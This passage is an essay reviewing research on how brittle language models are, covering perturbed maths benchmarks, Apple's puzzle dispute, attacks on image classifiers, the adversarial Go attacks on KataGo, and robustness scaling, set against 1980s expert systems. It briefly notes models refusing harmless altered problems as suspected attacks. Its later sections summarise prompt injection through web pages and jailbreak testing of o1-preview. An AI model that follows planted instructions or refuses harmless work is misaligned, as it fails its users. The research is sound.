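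Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the first study claimed. After they allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. One model, phi-2, stopped having trouble with the variants when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, so it had probably set up the problems correctly and then miscalculated. The only models for which they found no explanation other than the repetition of learned patterns were gemma-2-9b and Mathstral.

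A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, since 100 templates are too few to detect a modest change reliably. All 20 models were also small and old by 2026 standards. But the rerun undermines the claim that changing the names and numbers in a problem exposes a general inability to reason.

The irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy by far more than chance could explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the remarks were irrelevant. Apple had not released the problems containing these remarks, so for the post Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new remark for each of about a thousand problems. When all the usable remarks were included, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost accuracy much as the models of 2024 had.

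GPT-5.5 then checked whether each of the 945 remarks could reasonably affect the calculation, and judged only 117 truly irrelevant. One of the 117 says that some of the boys in a group are siblings of some of the girls. One of the rejected remarks says that officials reviewed three of a player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly does change the player's total. On the 117 problems with irrelevant remarks, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

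The GPT-4o in this rerun was the version current when Apple published its study, so progress in language models cannot explain why the model's drop disappeared. Either many of the original remarks were ambiguous, or the check left only the easy ones. The second possibility is a real concern because the checker, GPT-5.5, was itself a language model. If the same remarks tend to mislead both GPT-5.5 and the models under test, it will label those remarks ambiguous and remove the problems that would have shown a weakness. Claude Opus, used as a second checker, kept 36 percent of the remarks, compared with GPT-5.5's 12 percent, and its judgments of particular remarks often differed, but the drop was indistinguishable from zero on its selection too.

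The kiwi problem shows why the dispute is hard to settle by argument. Read literally, the problem has one answer, because a small kiwi is still a kiwi. The post replies that people seldom mention a detail for no reason, so a reader may suppose that the small ones don't count. Some schoolchildren would presumably subtract them too. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a pupil with real understanding would vary less than the models did when only the names change, but they give no pupils' scores. Giving the same problems to a few classrooms of children would show how much of the drop is peculiar to language models.

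Another 2026 study, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, used the same 100 problems and varied both the kind of change and its strength. It found that irrelevant material caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, the weak model in its sample, and that stronger models mostly coped with paraphrases and changes of format. Earlier research on this material had reported that reordering a problem's sentences lowered accuracy by over 30 percent.

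### Old weaknesses in smaller models

Weaker models are still in use in 2026. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tested three widely used open models by changing the wording of problems but not their meaning, for example by renaming a character or replacing "$5" with "5 dollars". The models changed their answers to between 28.8 and 45.1 percent of the problems. These percentages include answers that went from wrong to right, so a model can change a third of its answers and keep nearly the same score. But a person who had understood the problem would have no reason to change the answer.

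*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for schools. On average, scores fell by only 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open models also did fairly well when the change replaced words, but some, including a Qwen3 model and DeepSeek R1, scored zero when the change distorted the order or layout of the text.

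A fall to zero is as abrupt as MYCIN's "unrecognized response", but it results from a change in the problem's format rather than its subject. The same models could do the mathematics when the text looked normal. The benchmark also records cases in which a model refuses an altered problem because its safety training has led it to mistake odd-looking text for an attack. Such a refusal could count as a warning, but it gives the user the wrong reason.

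### When the old method stops working

Most of these changes alter only the numbers in the solution. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models detect when a small change makes the familiar solution wrong. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection drawn from American school competitions, and had doctoral students write two new versions of each. The original method still works on the simple version but fails on the hard one, even though the hard version's wording is nearly the same as the original's.

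In one of the originals, ten people sit around a table and someone picks three of them at random. The problem asks for the probability that the three were in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a certain order, and the first presenter has to sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The three must still be neighbours, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solution required all three people to sit consecutively but left out the order, and its answer was 1/12.

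| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The simple changes hardly affected the performance of the two reasoning models at the top of the table. Huang and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 study that found relative drops of 58 to 80 percent after changing the numbers in problems from the same collection. All 18 models they tested did worse on the hard versions.

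Brittleness explains only part of that fall, because the hard versions really are harder. Their writers often raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for trial and error, and strong students would lose marks on them too. To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed about 40 percent of o1-mini's errors (eight answers) and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (five answers) to memorised methods, as in the table problem. The share was higher for the stronger model, as one would expect if ordinary calculation errors disappear first as models improve.

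*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (October 2026) comes closer to testing current models on this point. It uses pairs of problems from computer science. One problem in each pair is in the class P, which means a program can solve it in a reasonable time even when it is large. The other is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that does so in every case. Several language models, working together, repeatedly rewrote each problem to make it harder to recognise and solve. Twelve models then tried the original and the final version.

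Average accuracy fell from 86.0 to 56.4 percent on the problems in P and from 61.4 to 41.9 percent on the NP-complete ones. The models lost most on problems they had almost mastered:

| Problem in P | Original | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Clique / independent set (groups of points in a network) | 99.0% | 46.7% |
| SAT (whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) | 94.0% | 45.4% |
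| 3-D matching (sorting items into compatible threes) | 55.0% | 47.7% |

After rewriting, the models did about equally well on all three, as if nearly all of the earlier advantage had come from recognising the textbook version. Among these experiments, this is the best recent evidence for the skeptics, but the procedure may have produced part of the pattern. Problems that the models kept solving went through more rounds of rewriting, which would tend to level out the scores whatever the reason for the models' success. This kind of rewriting is also closer to a deliberate attack than to a sample of ordinary variants, so the results do not show how often models would fail on a problem that a colleague happened to phrase unusually.

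### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, made puzzles longer instead of changing their wording. One of its four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third. The player can move only the top disk of a stack and must never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules stay the same however many disks there are, but a solution for *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves.

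The study compared the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 with versions that answered without extended reasoning. The versions without it did better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on the hardest, however much computation they had available. This looked like the kind of boundary beyond which expert systems failed. A model that had learned the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi should be able to use the same method with two more disks.

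*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that a long answer can fail without any failure of method. If a model gets each small piece of its answer right with probability *p*, and the answer has *T* pieces, the chance of a perfect answer is *p*<sup>T</sup>. For 10,000 pieces and a *p* of 0.9999, that is just under 37 percent. Applied to single moves, the same formula gives these chances of a flawless solution:

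| Disks | Moves needed | 99.9% of moves right | 99.99% of moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | 4% |

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would seem to master the puzzle at five disks and fail at twelve, even though its understanding is the same at both sizes. The difference would arise because the length of the answer grows exponentially with the number of disks.

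The reply also found an outright error in River Crossing, another of the puzzles. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. These have no solution, and a model would have scored zero for correctly answering that there is none. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same criticism after examining the two puzzles separately.

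The replies have limits. The impossible cases affect only River Crossing, and the formula assumes that a model never catches its own mistakes, which is much truer of some models than others. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted mathematical errors in models' intermediate steps and measured how much the accuracy of their final answers fell. It fell by 58 percent for a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters and by 56 percent for a Gemma model with 4 billion, but by only 7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 3 percent for the largest Qwen3 model. Large models of 2026 usually recover from a bad step, so the formula should understate their chances of solving a long puzzle.

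Comparing puzzles can also show whether length is the whole explanation. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives the length of the shortest solution to Apple's puzzle with jumping checkers as (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves. When *n* is 10, that is 120 moves, compared with 1,023 for ten disks. If slips were equally likely on every move of every puzzle, a model should fail after about the same number of moves in each. If it fails much sooner in one, that puzzle must involve something it handles badly.

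Expert systems, by contrast, applied their rules reliably. A program with the right rule for moving disks would apply it 32,767 times without error, because its inference engine works the same way on every cycle. The rules in MYCIN and XCON were sometimes wrong or missing, but the programs did not make mistakes partway through applying the rules they had. Unless it writes a program to do the work, a language model that can explain a method may therefore fail at a long calculation that a 1980s computer could do perfectly.

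### Telling memory from carelessness

A model can get an altered problem wrong because it memorised the original solution, has a weak grasp of the method, or made a slip it would not repeat. These causes have different implications for brittleness, but a single accuracy figure does not distinguish them.

Memorisation is easiest to detect when researchers know what a model trained on. The MATH collection has separate training and test parts, and Huang and colleagues used problems from both. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3 percent of the original training problems but only 5.2 percent of the original test problems. On the simple variants, it solved 7.3 and 7.8 percent respectively. Its advantage on the training problems disappeared when their details changed, so it had evidently stored solutions to particular problems. o1-mini did about as well on the test problems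 (94.8 percent) as on the training problems (93.9 percent).

Outsiders don't know what most commercial models were trained on. The training data may include test questions or close copies of them, a problem researchers call contamination. One remedy is to keep making new questions. *GSM-SEM* generates fresh variants of school problems each time someone runs it, changing the facts in the story but keeping the calculation and the answer. A model therefore gains little from having seen earlier variants. But because the answer stays the same, a model that had memorised the original problem and recognised it in the variant would still answer correctly. *MATH-Perturb* avoids this because both of its versions have new answers.

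*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four reasoning models of 2025 scored between 95.6 and 97.2 percent on multiple-choice questions from Japan's national medical examination. Such high scores don't show whether a model worked through the case or matched its description to a familiar answer. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers". Suppose a question describes a typical case of appendicitis but no longer offers appendicitis as a diagnosis. Someone who has worked out the diagnosis will see that it is missing, but someone looking for the most familiar match may choose the next best option.

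The change also alters the task, because candidates must be confident enough to reject all the other options instead of recognising one good answer. In medicine, one of those options may be defensible as a second choice. Doctors might well lose marks on the altered questions too, so only the amount by which a model's loss exceeds theirs measures its reliance on patterns.

Researchers can find slips by running the same problem several times. A model that lacks the method should fail nearly every time, whereas one that has the method but slips will sometimes succeed. Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the hard version of the round-table problem 20 times, and it was right half the time. Of its wrong answers, 30 percent came from falling back on the memorised solution to the original problem. So the model could solve the hard version, but the memorised solution sometimes interfered.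 Most benchmarks run each problem only once and would have recorded either a success or a failure of reasoning.

Testing people on the same variants is the best way to tell whether a change makes a problem harder in general or only harder for models. Lewis and Mitchell's test with altered alphabets is still one of the clearest examples. Without human results for comparison, a model's 16-point drop on a hard variant could mean that the model is brittle or only that the variant is harder.

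### Where the errors lie

MYCIN's builders could print the list of organisms it covered, and even its faults on those organisms, such as its advice on cholera, were the same every time. Once someone had noticed the cholera fault, a hospital could have avoided using the program for cholera patients until someone fixed the fault.

The errors in these experiments are scattered among similar problems that the model mostly solves. GPT-4 could decode a sentence enciphered with a shift of 13 but not the same sentence with a shift of 12. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a problem about a round table on one attempt and failed it on the next. Success on one version of a problem is good evidence that the model will solve the next version, but weaker evidence than it would be for a rule-based program or a competent person. A tester can estimate how often a model will fail on problems of a given kind, but usually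 can't predict which ones it will fail.

The errors are scattered, but they become more common when the answer is an improbable piece of text, when a familiar method almost fits, and when an answer is so long that one slip ruins it. This partly supports a prediction one can draw from Brachman and Levesque, that errors would become rare on familiar cases and stay common on unfamiliar ones. But fewer cases are now unfamiliar. A cipher with a shift of 12 was unfamiliar in 2023, but by late 2024 a reasoning model could handle it as long as the message was an ordinary sentence. The best models of 2026 do almost as well when someone rewords or rearranges a competition problem, as one would also expect from Gwern's account of shortcuts as an early stage of learning.

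The experiments provide much less evidence about whether models recognise their own limits, because most of them count only right and wrong answers. o1's longer reasoning on rare ciphers is a measurable sign of difficulty, but a user who sees only the decoded message can't see that sign. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* reports a similar sign in Apple's puzzles: models wrote much less once a puzzle was too long for them, which the paper interprets as implicit recognition that they could not finish. Stopping early is useful to the user only if the output also states that the model has given up.

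Scattered errors are harder to guard against than a known gap. A ban on problems about round tables would have blocked ten of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's right answers along with its ten wrong ones. It also would not have prevented errors on other problems that an old solution almost fits.

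## Failures found by deliberate attack

A system that handles almost every ordinary variant of a problem can still have a weakness that an attacker can find and exploit at will. Skeptics see this as another sign that high average skill hides a deficiency. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and the board game Go, with some from language models.

### Pictures that only a network misreads

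An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to a category, such as "car". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made such networks misclassify pictures by changing them so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They used a computer search to find the changes, and it succeeded on every picture they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered pictures as ostriches.

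When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, a network still identified 51 percent correctly. It identified none correctly after much smaller changes designed to fool it. Testing the network on noisy pictures would therefore have made it seem safer than it was.

The changes also carried over between networks. A second, separately trained network misclassified 20 percent of the altered digits designed for the first, but none of the digits altered with stronger random noise. The remark about sleeping cats similarly carried over between language models.

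### Defects or fragile patterns

Separately trained networks can share these errors, which suggests that the errors are not accidents of one network's training. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed them to the largely linear way in which networks combine their inputs. When a network sums over thousands of pixels, invisible changes to each pixel can have a large combined effect if they all push in the same direction. Networks with different designs share this linearity, which would explain why they also share errors.

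*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the networks are responding to real patterns. Training rewards a classifier only for correct labels, so it learns to use any pattern that predicts them, including patterns too faint for people to notice. An attacker can therefore change the label on a picture of a dog by reversing a faint pattern associated with dogs, while leaving the ears and tail as they were.

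To test this, they made small changes to pictures so that an existing classifier mislabelled them, and then kept the wrong labels as the official ones. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". To a person, the collection looked randomly mislabelled. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures from a standard set with ten categories. It got 63.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and about 10 percent for guessing. The invisible changes were almost the only connection between the training pictures and their labels, so those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the labelled categories.

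Ilyas and colleagues conceded that other causes might exist, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found evidence that attacks exploit both fragile patterns in the data and defects in individual networks. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting values. An altered picture probably exploits a pattern in the data if the other four networks also misclassify it, and exploits a defect in the attacked network if only that network does. Many of the weakest successful attacks relied on defects, while stronger ones mostly used fragile patterns.

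Crawford and colleagues designed pictures to fool only this network. After random flips, crops and small rotations, the network returned to the correct label for about 86 percent of them. Pictures from an ordinary attack kept their wrong label about 95 percent of the time after the same changes.

Their results also weaken the evidence from a second 2019 experiment, in which Ilyas's team tried to remove the fragile patterns from a set of pictures and reported that networks trained on the resulting pictures resisted attack. In the 2026 rerun, such a network got only 2.0 percent of attacked pictures right, compared with 61.6 percent for one trained directly on attacks. Crawford's team concluded that the supposedly clean pictures still contained fragile patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a more basic doubt about whether a network can learn good general representations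 of images from such patterns alone.

If fragile patterns are a large part of the cause, Gwern's argument that networks drop shortcuts as they see more data is incomplete. A faint pattern that really distinguishes cats from dogs gives right answers no matter how many pictures the network sees. More pictures of the same kind would not stop the network from using that pattern, so developers would have to deliberately train the network not to use it.

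This evidence supports the skeptics' view that scale doesn't cure brittleness, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of system fail for the same reason. MYCIN gave bad advice on cholera because it lacked something every doctor knows, whereas an image classifier that relies on invisible patterns uses information that people don't have.

### The Go program that lost to a weak player

Go players take turns placing stones on a board and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

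The first version of their attacker exploited a technicality by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the computer rules gave the attacker more points. After training with 0.13 percent of KataGo's training computation, it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). The researchers then wrote a rule by hand to restrict when KataGo could pass, much as DEC's staff might have patched XCON, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

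A new attacker trained against the patched program found a deeper weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This is a clear case of brittleness by McCarthy's second mark, because KataGo rated a win as almost certain while it was losing.

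The table gives the attackers' results against several versions of KataGo and one similar program. In the last four rows, the attacker had trained further against the defended program. Search is the number of positions the defender examined before each move.

| Defender | Search | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 100% | Wang |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang |
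| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% | Wang |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang |
| KataGo with some training on rings, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang |
| KataGo with more of this training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng |

The two results for the longest searches come from only 50 games each, but they show that looking ahead helps without solving the problem. Examining 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move, even on expensive home hardware.

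Amateurs could beat the attacker at Go, but it beat a program that beats professionals. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its trick from records of its games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several of the top programs.

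KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker had fallen to no wins in 50 games, but after more training the attacker won 47 percent of its games.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether stronger defences would hold. They attacked newer versions of KataGo, which had been trained much more on rings, and found a new form of the ring trick and an unrelated trick that made KataGo give stones away needlessly. They also ran nine rounds of training, alternating between an attacker and KataGo as the defender. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers. However, a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, won 81 percent of games when the defender searched 512 positions, but only 4 percent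 when the defender searched 4,096.

One possible explanation was KataGo's type of network, which analyses the board in small patches and might therefore misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program on a different type of network, and it lost to the same trick. They now suspect the training method. A program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that exploits rings, so it may not learn to judge them correctly.

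The Go results are strong evidence that average skill and robustness are different. KataGo was truly skilled, but more skill did not make it safe from attack. Go should also have been an easy case for robustness, because each turn allows only a limited set of moves and the game rewards exploiting an opponent's mistakes. The defences did make successful attacks harder, however, and a program can easily learn to resist any one fixed attacker. Wang's team also acknowledged that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The suspected cause is that they learn from games against themselves, which does not apply directly to language models because they learn from the writing of many people.

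### Size, training and time to reason

Attackers may try to make a language model give a wrong answer or a forbidden one. A model that gives accurate but harmful information in response to a disguised request has broken its developers' rules, but the failure is not one of competence. Wrong answers are more relevant to the comparison with expert systems.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, counted how often an attack turned a right answer into a wrong one. They mainly tested models adapted to classify text, for instance as spam or ordinary email. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

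Size alone did not reliably make models harder to fool. On film reviews, attacks succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, one model was easier to fool than another that had about a fiftieth as many parameters. Size made no difference when models had to say which of two words was longer.

Adversarial training worked much better. Developers attack a model, add the inputs that fooled it to its training data with the correct answers, and repeat. Five rounds reduced the success rate of attacks from above 90 percent to below 20 percent on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation, and they adapted better to a moderately different attack. No model reliably resisted an attack that differed greatly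 from those used in training.

Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size they studied, attacks succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and if that trend continued, very large models would eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. That prediction extrapolates a long way from models that are small by 2026 standards.

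Another possible defence is to give a model more time to reason, which OpenAI researchers tested in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They began with a bleak view of the field, quoting the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's remark that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". They thought scaling up pretraining had done little, if anything, for robustness.

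One set of experiments tested attacks on the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, which had not been trained to resist them. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened when an attacker planted instructions in a web page to divert the model from a user's question. Very short reasoning was sometimes safer than slightly longer reasoning, apparently because the model needed some computation to do what the attacker wanted.

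o1-preview was also harder for human testers to break at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. Forty testers tried to get it to violate its content rules without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest, but the three settings in between differed little. In an automated test with harmful requests, extra reasoning made almost no difference. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules, because an attacker could often rephrase a request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company whose model was being tested.

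Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that extra reasoning also protects smaller open models, but makes them less robust if the attacker can see the intermediate steps. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, because the model can apply its instructions to an attacked input only if that input still resembles its training data closely enough. Reasoning therefore seems to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

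These experiments show which methods help, but not how robust the leading models of 2026 are. The October 2026 experiment with rewritten computer science problems gives some indication, since models still lost a lot of accuracy when other models searched for difficult versions of the problems.

Little evidence suggests that a larger network alone will fix language models' vulnerability to deliberate attack. Scaling, further training and longer reasoning have together clearly reduced it, but a defence that seems complete against known attacks can still fail against a new one.

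### What expert systems can be compared with

Researchers hardly tested expert systems with deliberate attacks. MYCIN accepted only fixed phrases, so an attacker could not change its input invisibly, as one can by altering pixels in an image. Attackers also had little to gain, since a doctor who lied to MYCIN would only have received bad advice, and an engineer who fooled XCON would have received a computer that did not work.

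The nearest expert-system equivalents are the male patient with amniotic fluid and the Chevrolet with measles. In both cases a person deliberately typed in something absurd, and the program accepted it. But these are anecdotes, and nobody searched systematically for such inputs or measured how often they succeeded. The car loan program shows that deliberately false inputs could have been a real danger. An applicant who learned that it rewarded long employment could easily have claimed twenty years in a job, as the 18-year-old apparently did by mistake.

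Expert systems may therefore have been as easy to defeat as KataGo, or easier, but there are no win rates for them to compare. This weakness did not cause their decline, which had more to do with upkeep, inconvenience and the narrow range of jobs they could do. Their decline is therefore not evidence that vulnerability to attack will stop language models.

A skeptic can reply that the resemblance lies deeper. In Brachman and Levesque's account, a system without common sense has nothing to fall back on once its expertise fails, and it makes little difference whether an attacker or an unusual patient causes the failure. The Go results give this some support. Tseng's team notes that amateurs easily learn to recognise the rings and that people can teach novices to defend against them. The different forms of the trick look much alike to a person and are about equally easy to stop. KataGo was trained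 on many examples and still failed on new forms, as one would expect if it had learned particular positions but not the general idea.

But "lack of understanding" explains little if the only evidence for it is the failure itself. KataGo also had a more specific weakness, which was that it could not learn during play. Its attacker could try the same trick thousands of times on an unchanging copy, while a human professional who lost a ring of stones once would be wary in the next game. XCON also repeated a mistake until somebody edited its rules.

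Unlike both programs, language models can take a warning in words. In OpenAI's arithmetic tests, the prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage whose contents the attacker controlled. The model often followed the attacker anyway when it had little time to reason, but with more time it usually ignored the passage as told, although nobody had trained it on those attacks.

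## Whether repairs carry over and reliability keeps up

If training a language model on some cases also removes errors on others, improving it is unlike maintaining XCON, and the argument that language models will fail as expert systems did loses its main support. The remaining errors might still be too frequent or too hard to predict for anyone to leave the model unattended.

### Post-training as a new expert system

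The economist Gary Smith compares post-training to expert systems in Mind Matters' *Why LLMs (chatbots) Won’t Lead to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his account, researchers realised that pretraining on ever larger databases would not stop models from inventing facts, so they used post-training to correct the mistakes. He grants that expert systems can be very useful where a flowchart leads to the answer, as in tax software. But somebody has to keep their knowledge correct and current, they can become very large and expensive to maintain, and they can't reliably answer questions that nobody anticipated.

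Cost alone might not stop companies that can spend billions. The claim about unanticipated questions is more serious because, if it is true, post-training does little beyond the cases its designers thought of.

Smith thinks a bigger obstacle is that many important decisions, such as whom to hire or whether to settle a lawsuit, depend on probabilities that nobody can calculate from a formula or past records. People weigh a wide range of information and form a personal judgement. Smith finds it inconceivable that a language model, with or without an expert system attached, could produce probabilities that match its user's beliefs. It could ask the user for them, but he doubts that this would count as AGI. That is a strange standard, since a human adviser also has to ask what a client believes.

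His comparison fits some kinds of post-training better than others. A company that pays doctors to write model answers is collecting knowledge from specialists, much as MYCIN's builders did. In reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, people supply the problems and the checking method, and the model finds its own way to the answer. Both methods differ from adding a rule, because a training example adjusts weights that the network also uses for other problems. Training can therefore improve or worsen the model's answers to those problems, and only testing it on them can show how far the effects spread.

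### How far a repair spreads

Outside researchers test whether repairs carry over by giving models tasks that their training is unlikely to have included. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A program generated the lists, so no model could have memorised the answers.

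All but the smallest models handled the first word almost perfectly. But when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. One reason was that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When Sinha and colleagues wrote false totals into the record of earlier turns, the models became less accurate at later additions, and accuracy fell further with more false totals. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if the record had no errors, but they too got worse if it did. Telling models to check their own answers did not completely solve the problem.

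Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier total was wrong. The training seems to have fixed many errors at once, since nobody had to list the additions that went wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it may have taught the models to produce a correct result rather than a likely continuation of the text. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the models' reasoning from earlier turns is not included in their input. Removing the earlier turns from the input of ordinary models also helped, so the training may not account for all of the improvement.

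Other signs also suggest that repairs carry over to new cases. For example, models learned to decline factual questions their developers had never seen. But adversarial training protected text classifiers against attacks moderately different from those used in training, and not against very different ones.

Whether improvements in one field carry over to another is harder to establish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by a time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, that a model is predicted to complete with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential growth in several fields outside software, though at different levels. A note on the limitations of METR's original study, written by one of its main authors (METR, 2026), puts horizons for visual work on a computer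 40 to 100 times lower than those for software, partly because of poor perception.

Growth in many fields at once could come from general training that improves everything, or from exercises that developers build for each field separately. The METR note points out that developers can train a model on any task that a program can grade. An outsider who sees a model improve at a new kind of task therefore can't tell whether the improvement carried over from other training or came from exercises built for that task.

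Tasks without an automatic grader are a better test. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while some of the models' other capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

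OpenAI's records of its own research give some reason to doubt that ability depends only on exercises a program can check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the estimated share of tasks that agents (models that use tools to carry out a job) finished without human help between August and October 2026: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis, 43 percent for building research infrastructure, and only 25 percent for writing the software that runs finished models. A program can check software far more easily than a memo, so if only checkable exercises mattered, one would expect the opposite order. However, the communication tasks may have been easier, and these are OpenAI's own estimates.

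Repairs can also cause new errors, as they did when OpenAI made GPT-6 Luna's replies shorter and less flattering. XCON's maintainers had similar trouble with their broad rules, but they could read the rules to see what a change would affect. Language model developers have to retest the model on everything they care about.

Smith's claim is too strong, because training does fix cases that nobody foresaw. But the evidence for this is strongest within one kind of task. If developers have to build separate training exercises for each kind of work, they will still have many to build, though far fewer than there are individual errors.

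### Small errors over many steps

The arithmetic of long puzzle solutions applies to any job that a single mistake would ruin. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right has about a 37 percent chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is about 90 percent.

Sinha and colleagues turn this calculation round to find how long a job can be. If *p* is the chance of success at each step and *s* is the chance of success required for the whole job, the number of steps is

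H = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Success per step | Chance of 100 steps without a mistake | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of job a model can manage. Raising accuracy from 99.8 to 99.9 percent does this, but the improvement would hardly show on a test of short questions. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can create an illusion of slowing progress.

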